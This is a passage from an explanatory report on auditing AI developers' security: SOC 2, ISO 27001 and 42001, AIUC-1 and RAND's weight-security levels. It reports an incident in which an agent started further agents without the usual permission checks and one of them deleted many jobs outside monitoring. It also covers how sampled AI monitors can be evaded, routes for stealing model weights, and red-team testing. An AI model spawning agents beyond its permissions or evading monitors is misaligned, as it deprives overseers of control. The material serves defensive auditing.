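The auditor then looks for the cause. The manager may have forgotten to report one resignation, or the automatic link between the payroll and login systems may have broken for a month. The auditor may test more leavers and check whether anyone used the account during the nine days. The company's management can add a response to the report, such as a promise to repair the link, but the auditor may not have tested the repair.

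An auditor can still give a favorable opinion after finding an exception. The auditor asks whether, despite the failure, Larkfield's controls gave reasonable assurance that it met its commitments. If the engineer's account needed a hardware key that Larkfield had already taken back, the auditor may reasonably conclude that the controls did. How much an exception should worry a customer is a separate judgment that depends on what the customer entrusts to Larkfield.

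The auditor chooses among four opinions. A problem is material if it could reasonably affect the decisions of the people who rely on the report, and pervasive if it goes well beyond one limited area.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | How it might arise at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence supports the assertion in all material respects | One account stayed open for nine days, but other controls kept it from being useful |
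| Qualified | A material problem is not pervasive, or the auditor could not get enough evidence about one limited area | Half of the sampled weight transfers had only one approval, but everything else worked |
| Adverse | Problems are both material and pervasive | Former staff kept access, engineers approved their own code and nobody reviewed alerts |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the possible effects are material and pervasive | Larkfield lost most of its access and transfer records for the period |

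A "clean report" usually means one with an unqualified opinion, but it can still contain exceptions, as the first row shows. A disclaimer means the auditor gives no opinion, so it should not reassure a reader, even though the auditor has not accused the company of any particular failure.

### Type 1 and Type 2 compared

If Larkfield chooses March 31 as the date for a Type 1 report, the auditor might check the case of one person who left recently to confirm that the one-day rule is in use. The report would not include the detailed list of tests and results that comes with a Type 2 report.

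A Type 2 report covering January to June cannot be ready before July, because the auditor has to examine the whole period. It also takes more work than a Type 1 report. If Larkfield has 60 controls, the auditor might examine one instance of each for a Type 1 report, or 60 items. A Type 2 report would require 680 items if 25 of the controls operate frequently and need 25 samples each, 20 are quarterly and need two each, and 15 are automated and need one each. A Type 2 examination generally costs more and takes far more of the staff's time, but the fee won't rise elevenfold because the planning and much of the writing are similar.

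| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No waiting period, so a report can follow soon after the chosen date | The period itself, plus time to finish testing and writing |
| Cost | Lower | Higher, mainly because of repeated tests |
| Evidence | The design of controls on one date | The design of controls and how they operated over the period |

A Type 1 report is a reasonable first step for a company that is new or has just rebuilt its systems, and so has no history to test. But it is weak evidence for anyone deciding whether to entrust valuable data to a developer, because many access controls fail through neglect, which takes time to appear.

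### Why two clean reports can mean different things

*Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* points out that the criteria prescribe what to evaluate, but the provider decides how its controls address each criterion. Companies therefore have an incentive to favor controls that produce good-looking evidence. A second invented developer, Calder Labs, sells much the same service as Larkfield and also has an unqualified Type 2 opinion.

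| Subject | Larkfield | Calder Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment about weights | Only named accounts can read them, and two people approve each transfer | None |
| Logging in | Physical security keys for everyone | Passwords plus a code from a phone |
| Reviewing who has access | Monthly, including AI agents and contractors | Once a year, employees only |
| What counts as a change | Code, models, instructions and tools | Code |
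| Checking the data center operator | Larkfield's staff inspect the site | Staff read the operator's SOC 2 report |

An auditor tested each company's controls against the same criteria, and both opinions may be correct. But nobody tested whether Calder's staff can copy its model weights without approval, because Calder never said that they couldn't. A buyer can't learn this from the opinions alone and has to compare the commitments, controls and tests in the two reports.

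Auditors place some limit on a company's freedom to choose its controls. They have to consider whether each control is designed to suit its purpose, and they could object if Calder let ten people share one password. But the limit is loose, because the controls only have to suit Calder's own commitments.

Flexible criteria also have advantages. The 2017 criteria have remained useful through several generations of technology, while a fixed list of controls from that year would contain little about AI agents. Baker Tilly argues that companies can already address AI risks under the criteria, for example by restricting access to model code and training data, recording every model version, and planning for a compromised model. These are good controls, but each developer decides whether to include them, so buyers can't expect every clean SOC 2 report to cover the same minimum set of AI-specific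 protections.

### The AICPA's position on AI

As of early December 2026, SOC 2 has no criteria written specifically for AI. The 2017 criteria, with the points of focus from 2022, still apply. Baker Tilly says the AICPA has not formally built the main AI governance frameworks, such as ISO 42001, into SOC 2.

The AICPA's draft of new criteria, published in October 2026, may soon change this. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the AI subjects in the draft's new points of focus, which include AI governance, model monitoring, management of training data, prompt manipulation (instructions that trick a model into misbehaving), data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. Theft of model weights is not on the list, although the general criteria on access would still apply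 to it.

If points of focus keep their present status, the new ones will prompt auditors and managers to ask better questions, but a developer can still get a clean report without addressing all of them. The draft would also combine overlapping criteria, remove some and add others. In *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG expects criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3; the current criteria are also used for other kinds of examination.

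The AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027. The new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, with earlier use allowed, so buyers may well receive reports under the old criteria during 2028. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a further proposal in November to update the criteria for the system description. The AICPA is also developing a separate certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The certification is in a pilot phase, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

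### Pending changes to how auditors work

The AICPA's attestation standards, a separate set of rules, govern how accountants carry out an examination. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), section 105 applies to every attestation, and section 205 adds rules for examinations in which management makes an assertion, as it does in SOC 2. Where these sections don't cover an issue, accountants often borrow from the AICPA's standards for financial audits and reviews, so different firms can handle the same problem differently.

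The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed revisions to both sections in February 2026. The most useful changes for SOC 2 concern evidence and risk. An examiner would have to evaluate more carefully whether information is relevant, reliable and detailed enough, and obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete. At Larkfield, the examiner would have to check the lists of leavers and transfers more closely before drawing a sample from them. The draft also has provisions on fraud and stronger requirements on breaches of law that affect the subject of the examination. According to the Journal of Accountancy, when an examination covers whether controls worked, the examiner would assess the risk in light of what each control is meant to achieve.

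These changes are still proposals. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), from a company that sells compliance services, reported that 23 responses had arrived by the June deadline and that the board was discussing them in August. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards* (2026) gave 2027 as the expected year of adoption. The changes would be mandatory only for engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029, almost 18 months after the proposed start date for the new criteria. Auditors could adopt the revised section 205 earlier if they also adopted the revised section 105. In the meantime, two firms examining the same developer under the new AI points of focus might still differ in how thoroughly they check the evidence it gives them.

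## ISO certificates and criteria written for AI

Many developers with a SOC 2 report also hold an ISO 27001 certificate for information security. The two audits use much of the same evidence, such as access records and staff interviews, but a SOC 2 auditor gives an opinion on the controls of one system, while an ISO auditor decides whether a company has a working management system for finding and dealing with its own security risks. Several organizations have also written criteria specifically for AI, which differ considerably in how much they cover model weights.

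### Preparing for ISO 27001

Larkfield AI, the invented developer, starts by deciding which parts of the business its management system will cover. It then writes a security policy, names the people responsible, audits itself at planned intervals and has its top managers review the results. These steps don't stop an attacker directly, but the standard is based on the idea that security measures deteriorate unless someone has the job of checking them.

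Next, Larkfield's managers assess risks by listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how damaging each event would be, and naming an owner for each risk. For example, they might list the risk that a criminal uses a contractor's account to copy an unreleased model. The managers can reduce a risk with controls, avoid it by giving up the activity that causes it, share it with an insurer or supplier, or accept it.

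ISO 27001 requires a consistent method for these decisions but sets no maximum level of risk. Larkfield could decide that defending its weights against a foreign intelligence service would cost too much, record that as an accepted risk, and still get its certificate. An auditor would object if nobody with authority had approved the decision or if managers had ignored their own scoring rules, but normally not just because another company would have spent more.

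Larkfield records the resulting controls in a statement of applicability. This lists every control the company considers necessary, the reason for it, and whether it is in place. The company also has to compare its list with the 93 reference controls in Annex A of the standard's 2022 edition and justify each one it leaves out. Annex A is for organizations of every kind and has no control specifically on model weights, but companies can add their own. Part of Larkfield's statement might look like this:

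| Control | Decision | Larkfield's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights (Annex A, 5.18) | Included, in place | Former staff and contractors could otherwise reach the weights |
| Data leakage prevention (Annex A, 8.12) | Included, partly in place | Alerts cover the API servers; alerts on the research cluster are due in June |
| Outsourced development (Annex A, 8.30) | Left out | Larkfield's own staff write all its code |
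| Two approvals for each weight transfer (Larkfield's own) | Included, in place | Annex A has nothing this specific |

A buyer who can get only one document besides the certificate should ask for this one. If the research cluster and weight store don't appear in it, the certificate is probably weak evidence that they are secure.

### The two-stage audit

A certifier (a "certification body" in the standards) then audits Larkfield under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rules for certifying any management system. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces these rules clause by clause.

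In stage 1, the auditors mainly study Larkfield's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2, the full audit. They point out anything likely to cause problems later, and Larkfield gets time to fix it. If they find that Larkfield has never audited itself, for example, they can postpone or cancel stage 2.

In stage 2, the auditors check whether Larkfield does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch people work and inspect records. As in a SOC 2 examination, they rely on samples, and they have to remind the client at the closing meeting that sampling leaves some uncertainty.

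When practice departs from the standard or from Larkfield's own rules, the auditors record a nonconformity. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can work as intended. Failing to review access to the weight store for a year might be major, while leaving two accounts open a few days too long would more likely be minor. Before the certifier can grant the certificate, Larkfield has to correct any major nonconformity and the certifier has to verify the correction. If the certifier can't verify it within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept Larkfield's plan to correct it, so a company can receive a new certificate while it still has known weaknesses.

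The rules also bar auditors from suggesting how to fix a nonconformity, since they could end up auditing their own advice. Someone who took no part in the audit must make the decision on the certificate.

### The three-year cycle

Suppose the certifier approves Larkfield on March 1, 2027. The first surveillance audit has to take place by March 1, 2028, and another follows in 2029. Before the certificate expires in 2030, the certifier audits the whole management system again.

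Surveillance audits are smaller than the original audit. The auditors always review Larkfield's internal audits, complaints, changes and progress on earlier nonconformities, but they may visit only some of the teams and systems. This suits a slow-changing company better than an AI developer, which may build a new training cluster and connect it to the weight store in the months between two visits.

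The rules partly allow for this. Larkfield must tell the certifier without delay about major changes to its management system, its ownership or the operations covered. The certifier may also visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint or a change, as long as it has explained beforehand under what conditions it would do so. If Larkfield refuses a surveillance audit, the certifier must suspend the certificate. A certificate on a website may therefore be out of date, but a buyer can ask the certifier for its current status, which certifiers normally have to provide.

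### Who checks the certifier

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes its standards in this field jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but neither body certifies companies. Certifiers do that, and accreditation bodies, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States and NABCB in India, assess the certifiers. They review a certifier's procedures, finances and staff competence and watch some of its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies in different countries also evaluate one another, which helps certificates from one country gain acceptance in another.

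Accreditation applies to one standard at a time. The accounting firm Aprio already had ANAB's accreditation for ISO 27001 but needed a separate one to certify AI management systems. The new accreditation took effect on April 24, 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

This chain gives buyers some protection against incompetent or careless certifiers. But ANAB does not audit the developer, and it sees only a fraction of any certifier's work. A firm without accreditation can also sell a certificate with "ISO 27001" printed on it, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark and confirm in that body's directory that the accreditation covers the standard in question.

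### A certificate beside a Type 2 report

An ISO certificate is usually a page or two long. It names the company and its sites, the standard, the activities covered, the certifier and the dates. A customer would learn from Larkfield's certificate that an accredited certifier found that its management system conformed to the standard within that scope, but not which controls the auditors tested, how many samples they took or what problems they found.

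A SOC 2 Type 2 report contains most of that information. A comment letter published by the CPPA, California's privacy regulator, describes SOC 2 reports as intended for users who need both assurance and detailed information about controls. If one of 25 sampled accounts stayed open for nine days, the report's readers would see that. The ISO auditors might record the same failure as a minor nonconformity in a report to Larkfield, but customers would see only the certificate.

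The ISO process has advantages too. Larkfield has to explain why it left out any of the 93 reference controls, while SOC 2 has no comparable list. ISO auditors also examine whether managers look for new risks and correct the causes of failures, which helps predict how the company will behave after the audit. Finally, a certifier can suspend a certificate, whereas a SOC 2 report only describes a past period and becomes outdated.

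For a customer deciding whether to upload sensitive files, a SOC 2 Type 2 report is stronger evidence about particular controls than an ISO certificate. The certificate is quicker to check and is a reasonable first filter. A developer can obtain either one without showing that it can protect against attackers of any particular skill level.

### ISO 42001 and its auditors

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. A company sets a policy for developing or using AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and writes a statement of applicability. It also assesses how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. The standard's reference controls cover areas such as the quality of training data, the life cycle of an AI system and the information that users receive.

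ISO 42001 covers how a developer governs AI, not how well its model weights would resist theft. The management system it requires has to consider security alongside many other concerns, including bias, poor data and harmful uses. A developer could have an excellent process for assessing how its models affect job applicants and still keep the weights on a poorly protected server. A good ISO 42001 auditor might notice the server, but the audit does not include trying to break into it.

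Certifiers of these AI management systems have an extra rulebook. ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 as a supplement to the general rules for certifiers, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess them. NABCB's checklist sets out its requirements:

- **Experience.** Each auditor needs at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, including or alongside at least one year related to AI systems. Each also needs 24 hours of relevant training and recent practice in auditing management systems.
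- **Independence.** A certifier may not advise its ISO 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name.
- **Scope.** The certifier has to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The risk assessment must also deal with facilities the company shares with others, such as a data center.
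- **Claims.** The certificate has to identify the version of the statement of applicability behind it and make clear that it does not authorize labels on products. A developer therefore can't advertise its chatbot as an ISO 42001-certified product.

One year of AI-related work is a modest requirement for someone auditing a frontier developer. The certifier can bring in technical experts, but an auditor must direct their work. For a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, auditors who have experience of three ISO 27001 audits, rather than three ISO 42001 audits, can also qualify to lead a team. Even the team leader may therefore have had little practice with the AI standard during 2026 and 2027.

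The scope rule is more promising. If the AI system is a language model, training it is plainly a significant process, so an auditor has good grounds to question a scope that excludes the research cluster. The auditor would then examine how Larkfield manages training, but would not test how well it protects the trained model.

ISO 42006 also has rules for developers that want to keep material secret from their auditors. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how controls work. If the certifier concludes that it can't do an adequate audit without the material, it must refuse to go ahead until the client arranges access. Otherwise the audit proceeds. The standard doesn't require the certificate to state what the client withheld, so a customer who wants to know has to ask.

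### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO 42001 certificate on January 13, 2025, describing itself as one of the first frontier AI labs to get one. Schellman, an American audit firm, issued the certificate under ANAB's accreditation. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* reports that Schellman became the first firm ANAB accredited for the standard in September 2024, after an eight-month process. Both the accreditation and the standard were still quite new when Anthropic was certified. ISO 42006 came out six months after Anthropic's announcement, so its final text could not have governed the initial audit. On the usual three-year cycle, Anthropic's recertification would be due around the start of 2028.

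Anthropic presented its ISO 42001 certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It listed the main elements as policies, testing and monitoring, transparency and clear responsibilities, which is a fair summary of what an AI management system contains. The list mentions security as one aim of the policies, but nothing in it concerns how hard it would be to steal Claude's weights, so the certificate is not evidence either way on that question.

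### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which deals more directly with engineering work, is a catalog of controls for companies that build, host or use AI. It has separate auditing instructions for each kind of company. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers companies that train and distribute models.

One control, AIS-04, requires a secure process for designing, developing, testing, deploying and operating software. For a model provider, that includes its models. At Larkfield, an auditor following the guidelines would proceed roughly as follows:

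1. Interview the people who lead model development about how security requirements enter training, validation and release.
2. Read the policies and check that they name a responsible official, get an annual review, and deal with AI-specific threats and the notebooks in which researchers write experimental code.
3. Obtain an inventory of all models that Larkfield built or changed during the period, then compare it with the logs of training jobs and the systems that deploy models.
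4. Pick a sample of those models and look for evidence of the required work on each, such as an analysis of threats, scans for vulnerable software and the results of adversarial testing.
5. Confirm that the process covers a model's whole life, including its retirement, and that testing looks for weaknesses which ordinary software tests would miss.
6. Verify that weights and checkpoints, the copies saved during training, have digital signatures and version numbers, and that Larkfield validates them before deployment.

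The third step helps check whether Larkfield's official list of models is complete, because the training logs may include an experimental model that Larkfield left off. Larkfield also controls the logs, but hiding a model in several systems takes more effort than leaving it off a list.

The last step concerns the weights. A digital signature stops matching if anyone alters the file. To test the control, the auditor could choose a released model, check its signature, and then ask Larkfield to load a harmlessly altered copy on a test server, which should reject it. A rejection is good evidence that Larkfield would catch tampering between the weight store and the API servers. The test doesn't show that the weights are safe from theft, because a stolen copy of a signed file works as well as the original. To assess that risk, the auditor has to examine controls on access and on transfers out of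 the store.

Another control, A&A-02, calls for independent assessments at least once a year. Under the guidelines, the auditor should obtain any SOC 2 or ISO reports and confirm that their scope includes training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems. Larkfield's original report, which covered only "the commercial API", would fail that check. Few other criteria direct auditors so explicitly to check whether a report covers a developer's research systems as well as its product.

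The guidelines leave much to the auditor, since they call for a "representative sample" without giving a size and set no pass mark. The value of a result also depends on who did the work, because a company can fill in the Alliance's questionnaires about itself, as xAI did for Grok. A company can instead have a CPA firm add controls from the matrix to a SOC 2 examination, which the AICPA's rules allow. If Larkfield did this, its customers would get an accountant's opinion and test results on AI-specific controls in the same report.

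### AIUC-1 and the AICPA

AIUC-1 applies to a particular AI agent or system of agents, whereas ISO 42001 applies to an organization. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also works in insurance, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover risks such as unauthorized actions and prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile instructions cause an agent to misbehave.

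The company chooses which agents to submit. AIUC then attacks them with test prompts, while an audit firm reviews other evidence. Sensiba (2026), one of these firms, says the auditor looks at production code, configuration and logs. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm to join, gathers audit evidence and reports on it, and AIUC issues the certificate. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, much more often than ISO surveillance audits take place.

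The number of tests varies. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 for an AI platform it built for its own work, including tests for invented facts and prompt injection. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports more than 5,000 simulations for a company that makes voice agents.

These samples are large compared with those in a SOC 2 examination, where 25 is common. If an agent passed 5,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.06%, by the same calculation as for Larkfield's leavers. But at that rate, an attacker who made 5,000 attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of at least one success, and software can make that many attempts quickly. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test, so someone who invents a new technique may succeed far more often.

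After the audit, the company gets a certificate, a badge for its website, and an audit report with the test results, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. A buyer should ask for the report, because the badge won't show which agent and version AIUC tested or how many attacks worked before the company made fixes.

AIUC publishes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and accredits the audit firms. Sensiba, for example, gained full accreditation in November 2026 after AIUC observed it auditing Cresta, which makes customer-service software. In the ISO system, separate organizations write the standard, certify the company and accredit the certifier. According to Schellman, AIUC's staff also help companies find and close gaps before the final audit. ISO 42006 forbids certifiers from doing this for their clients, because people are less likely to find fault with their own advice.

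The arrangement has practical benefits. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, and a company that writes its own tests can update them quickly when new attacks appear. Insurance could also encourage honesty, because whoever pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to want accurate tests. However, AIUC credits "leading insurers" with offering the policy for ElevenLabs. If those insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC would lose less money if its certificates were wrong. Fortune (2025) reports that a co-founder of Anthropic was among AIUC's early investors. This would be worth disclosing if AIUC certified an Anthropic agent.

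AIUC-1 is also part of a certification that the AICPA and AIUC announced in October 2026 and are now piloting. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. The pairing makes sense because SOC 2 auditors examine the company's controls over a system, while AIUC tests what the agent does under attack. If each keeps its present role, a buyer can expect both an accountant's opinion and test results.

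According to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, AICPA and AIUC call their certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. For a company that uses a customer-service agent, business risk may include the agent promising a refund or revealing another customer's address. That company often rents the underlying model from a developer and never holds the weights. Customers can therefore learn very little from the agent's certificate about security at the developer that trained the model.

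### Work at NIST, ETSI and ISO

Public standards bodies have also been writing security criteria for AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a large catalog of security controls that federal agencies use. In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays for AI, each of which selects controls from the catalog and adapts them to a particular situation. They cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlay for developers is the most relevant to Larkfield because it concerns how a company builds models as well as how others use them.

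NIST followed this in December 2025 with a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. It helps a company set priorities and is less suited to a pass-or-fail audit. NIST does not issue certificates for either document. A developer that says it is "aligned with NIST" may mean only that its own staff have read the guidance. A buyer should therefore ask who compared the company's controls with the guidance and which version they used.

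The European standards body ETSI has gone further with EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. They require developers to keep track of their assets, secure their infrastructure and protect confidential model weights proportionately. An auditor can test whether Larkfield has an inventory of its weights, but testing whether their protection is proportionate is harder because the standard does not define the attacker it must withstand.

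ISO and IEC have also worked on ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on security threats to AI systems. It could help a company identify attacks to include in its ISO 27001 risk assessment. However, a company cannot be certified against it, because it offers recommendations and certifiers need requirements to audit against.

### The criteria compared

In the table, "vouches for the auditor" means that an outside body checks the competence of the people who apply the criteria.

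| Criteria | Who writes them | Who applies them | Who vouches for the auditor | What comes out | Are weights and training systems covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | AICPA | A CPA firm | State licensing boards, and other CPA firms through peer review | A restricted-use report with an opinion; Type 2 adds test results | Only if the company puts them in scope and makes commitments about them |
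| ISO 27001 | ISO and IEC | A certifier | An accreditation body, such as ANAB | A certificate | Only if they are in scope; the company decides how much risk to accept |
| ISO 42001 | ISO and IEC | A certifier, under the extra rules of ISO 42006 | An accreditation body | A certificate | Training may be covered as a process to manage; resistance to theft is not measured |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | An outside auditor or the company itself | Depends on who does the audit | Findings, a self-assessment or part of another report | Yes, including signed weights and a check that audits cover training environments |
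| AIUC-1 | AIUC | AIUC runs the tests; an audit firm reviews other evidence | AIUC | A certificate, a badge and a report with test results | Not the main subject, which is agents in use |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (pilot) | AICPA and AIUC | CPA firms and AIUC, if their present roles continue | As for SOC 2 and AIUC-1 | Probably an opinion and test results | As for SOC 2 and AIUC-1 |
| NIST overlays and Cyber AI Profile | NIST | The company or an auditor it hires | No dedicated scheme | No NIST certificate | The proposed overlay for developers covers building models |
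| ETSI EN 304 223 | ETSI | The company or an auditor it hires | Depends on who does the audit | No certificate from ETSI | Yes, but the strength of protection is left open |

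## Auditing the protection of model weights against skilled attackers

A customer who uploads files to Larkfield AI mainly wants to know that its controls work, which SOC 2 and ISO audits can partly show. A government that fears the theft of a model wants to know whether a capable thief would get past those controls. To find out, an auditor has to pick a particular attacker and try to do what that attacker would do.

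### Why working controls may not stop a thief

Anthropic uses AI monitors to look for dangerous behavior in its internal use of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document Anthropic published that month, says the monitors' coverage ranges from all the output of some common agent tools to 0.2% or less of other internal traffic. An auditor could confirm that a monitor reads 0.2% of the traffic, as the company describes, and record that the control works. But if the monitor picks calls at random, an intruder who makes 100 calls has about an 82% chance that none are read (0.998^100).

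An attacker can also choose which route to take. RAND groups 38 ways of getting at the weights into nine categories, from running unauthorized code to bribing staff, and warns that strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. If a developer has a 95% chance of having closed off each category, independently of the others, it has only a 63% chance of having closed off all nine.

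Brundage and colleagues point out that a system can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe. At Larkfield, two people approve every transfer out of the weight store, and an automated job backs up the store each night. Both work as described. But if the backup server lets any engineer restore a file, an engineer can obtain the weights without anyone's approval. An auditor who tests each control separately may never notice this.

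The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives three purposes for hiring outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The paper covers tests of what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, not broader auditing, but the three purposes apply to security too. The first is confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own assessment by repeating tests, reviewing the methods or following the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. The second is robustness, in which they use their own methods, including attempts to defeat the safeguards. The third is supplementation, in which they provide skills or staff the developer lacks.

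A SOC 2 examination mostly provides confirmation, while an attempted break-in tests robustness. The Forum acknowledges that reviewing methods can't catch errors that appear only in testing. Readers should be especially careful with supplementation, because a developer can truthfully say that it "worked with outside experts" even if those experts helped build the defenses but never tested them.

### RAND's five security levels

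RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, to match each of its five security levels to a class of attacker. The experts estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND used these ratings to help decide which security level each defensive measure belongs to. For example, if an attack scored above 1 for criminal syndicates but not for weaker attackers, the measures against it first appear at security level 3 (SL3). Eight of the attacks were probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defense against them.

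| Level | Attacker it should thwart | Example measures | Testing in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and off laptops; logs of all sensitive interactions | Outside reviews; rewards for people who report flaws |
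| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Central weight storage; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard | An elite outside team with access to designs and code; tests of insiders and buildings |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware | Testers with experience of intelligence agencies; repeated attempts to take the weights |
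| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | A search for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

Each security level (SL) includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Standards of the kind auditors already use appear only as single items in long lists of measures. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, and SL4 includes the FedRAMP High baseline.

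RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 1 in 4 at SL3, 1 in 16 at SL4 and 1 in 256 at SL5. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off three of the four layers at SL4, the developer has in effect two layers, and an auditor who counts four overstates its security.

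RAND's lists give the estimated minimum for each level, and RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An auditor can use them to find gaps but shouldn't certify a company at SL3 just because it has every item. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some wanting the number cut to the low tens. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same company meets SL4, which is a good reason to require their reasoning along with the grade.

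The levels cover only theft of the weights. For research ideas, RAND's later study defined five matching levels.

### An audit built around an attacker

Suppose Larkfield says it meets SL3 and hires an auditor to test the claim. They first write down who the attacker is, because "skilled hackers" is too vague to test. They might specify a criminal group with ten specialists, six months and no inside help, and separately an angry researcher who already has normal access. RAND put both in the same class because they cost about as much to stop, but the defenses against them only partly overlap, so Larkfield could easily stop one and not the other.

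The list should probably include AI agents too. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company's monitoring did not cover these agents, and Anthropic learned what had happened from the deletions. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

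Next, the auditor traces the routes to the weights, working backwards from every copy. RAND names five settings in which models need protection: training, research, the developer's own use, the public API and installations on a customer's premises. For each setting, the auditor goes through RAND's nine categories of attack and notes which defences would have to fail. Many combinations will look absurd, but the auditor should write down why. Access to designs and code makes this work much faster. It also makes the test fairer, since a real attacker may spend more time studying a system than its developers did, while a paid tester may have only a few weeks.

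The testers then try the most promising routes. Larkfield can create a decoy file the same size as the real weights, store it under the same protections and ask the testers to take it, so that they don't need to touch the real weights. It should also start some tests with access already granted, such as a contractor's password or a researcher's ordinary account. Otherwise, the testers might spend all their time on the login page and learn nothing about the weight store. Only a few senior people at Larkfield should know the dates, so that everyone else responds to alarms as usual.

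A limit on outgoing data shows what such a test can measure. Anthropic has introduced preliminary limits of this kind around the systems that hold its weights, and it hopes that they will eventually make it very hard for a thief to finish copying before someone notices. Suppose Larkfield's weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second. A complete copy would take about 11.6 days. The testers start sending out the decoy, and Larkfield's security team cuts them off after three days, when 26% has gone. That is a pass, though an uncomfortable one. If the auditor then finds four exits, each with its own limit, a thief using all of them could finish in under three days and the same response would come too late. A SOC 2 auditor who checked the settings on each exit would have found four working controls. (RAND's experts argued about these limits as well. Some thought them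 extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.)

If the testers fail, the report has to explain why, because a failure alone is weak evidence. If every campaign by a team of this skill has the same chance of success, then by the calculation used earlier for samples, one failed campaign is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95%. After three failures the upper bound is 63%, and after ten it is still 26%. Nobody is likely to pay for ten campaigns, so most of the evidence has to come from the reason the testers failed. If a hardware limit stopped every attempt, it would probably stop other attackers of similar skill too. If the testers were caught only because one analyst happened to look at a log late at night, Larkfield was lucky. If they ran out of time, a thief with more time might have succeeded.

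The report should also list the routes that nobody tried. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors may do. Where the testers succeeded, Larkfield fixes the weakness and the testers try the same route again.

### A draft standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that brings together AI companies, data center operators and government specialists, is turning RAND's top security level into auditable requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first draft in March. The contributors named in its acknowledgments include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI.

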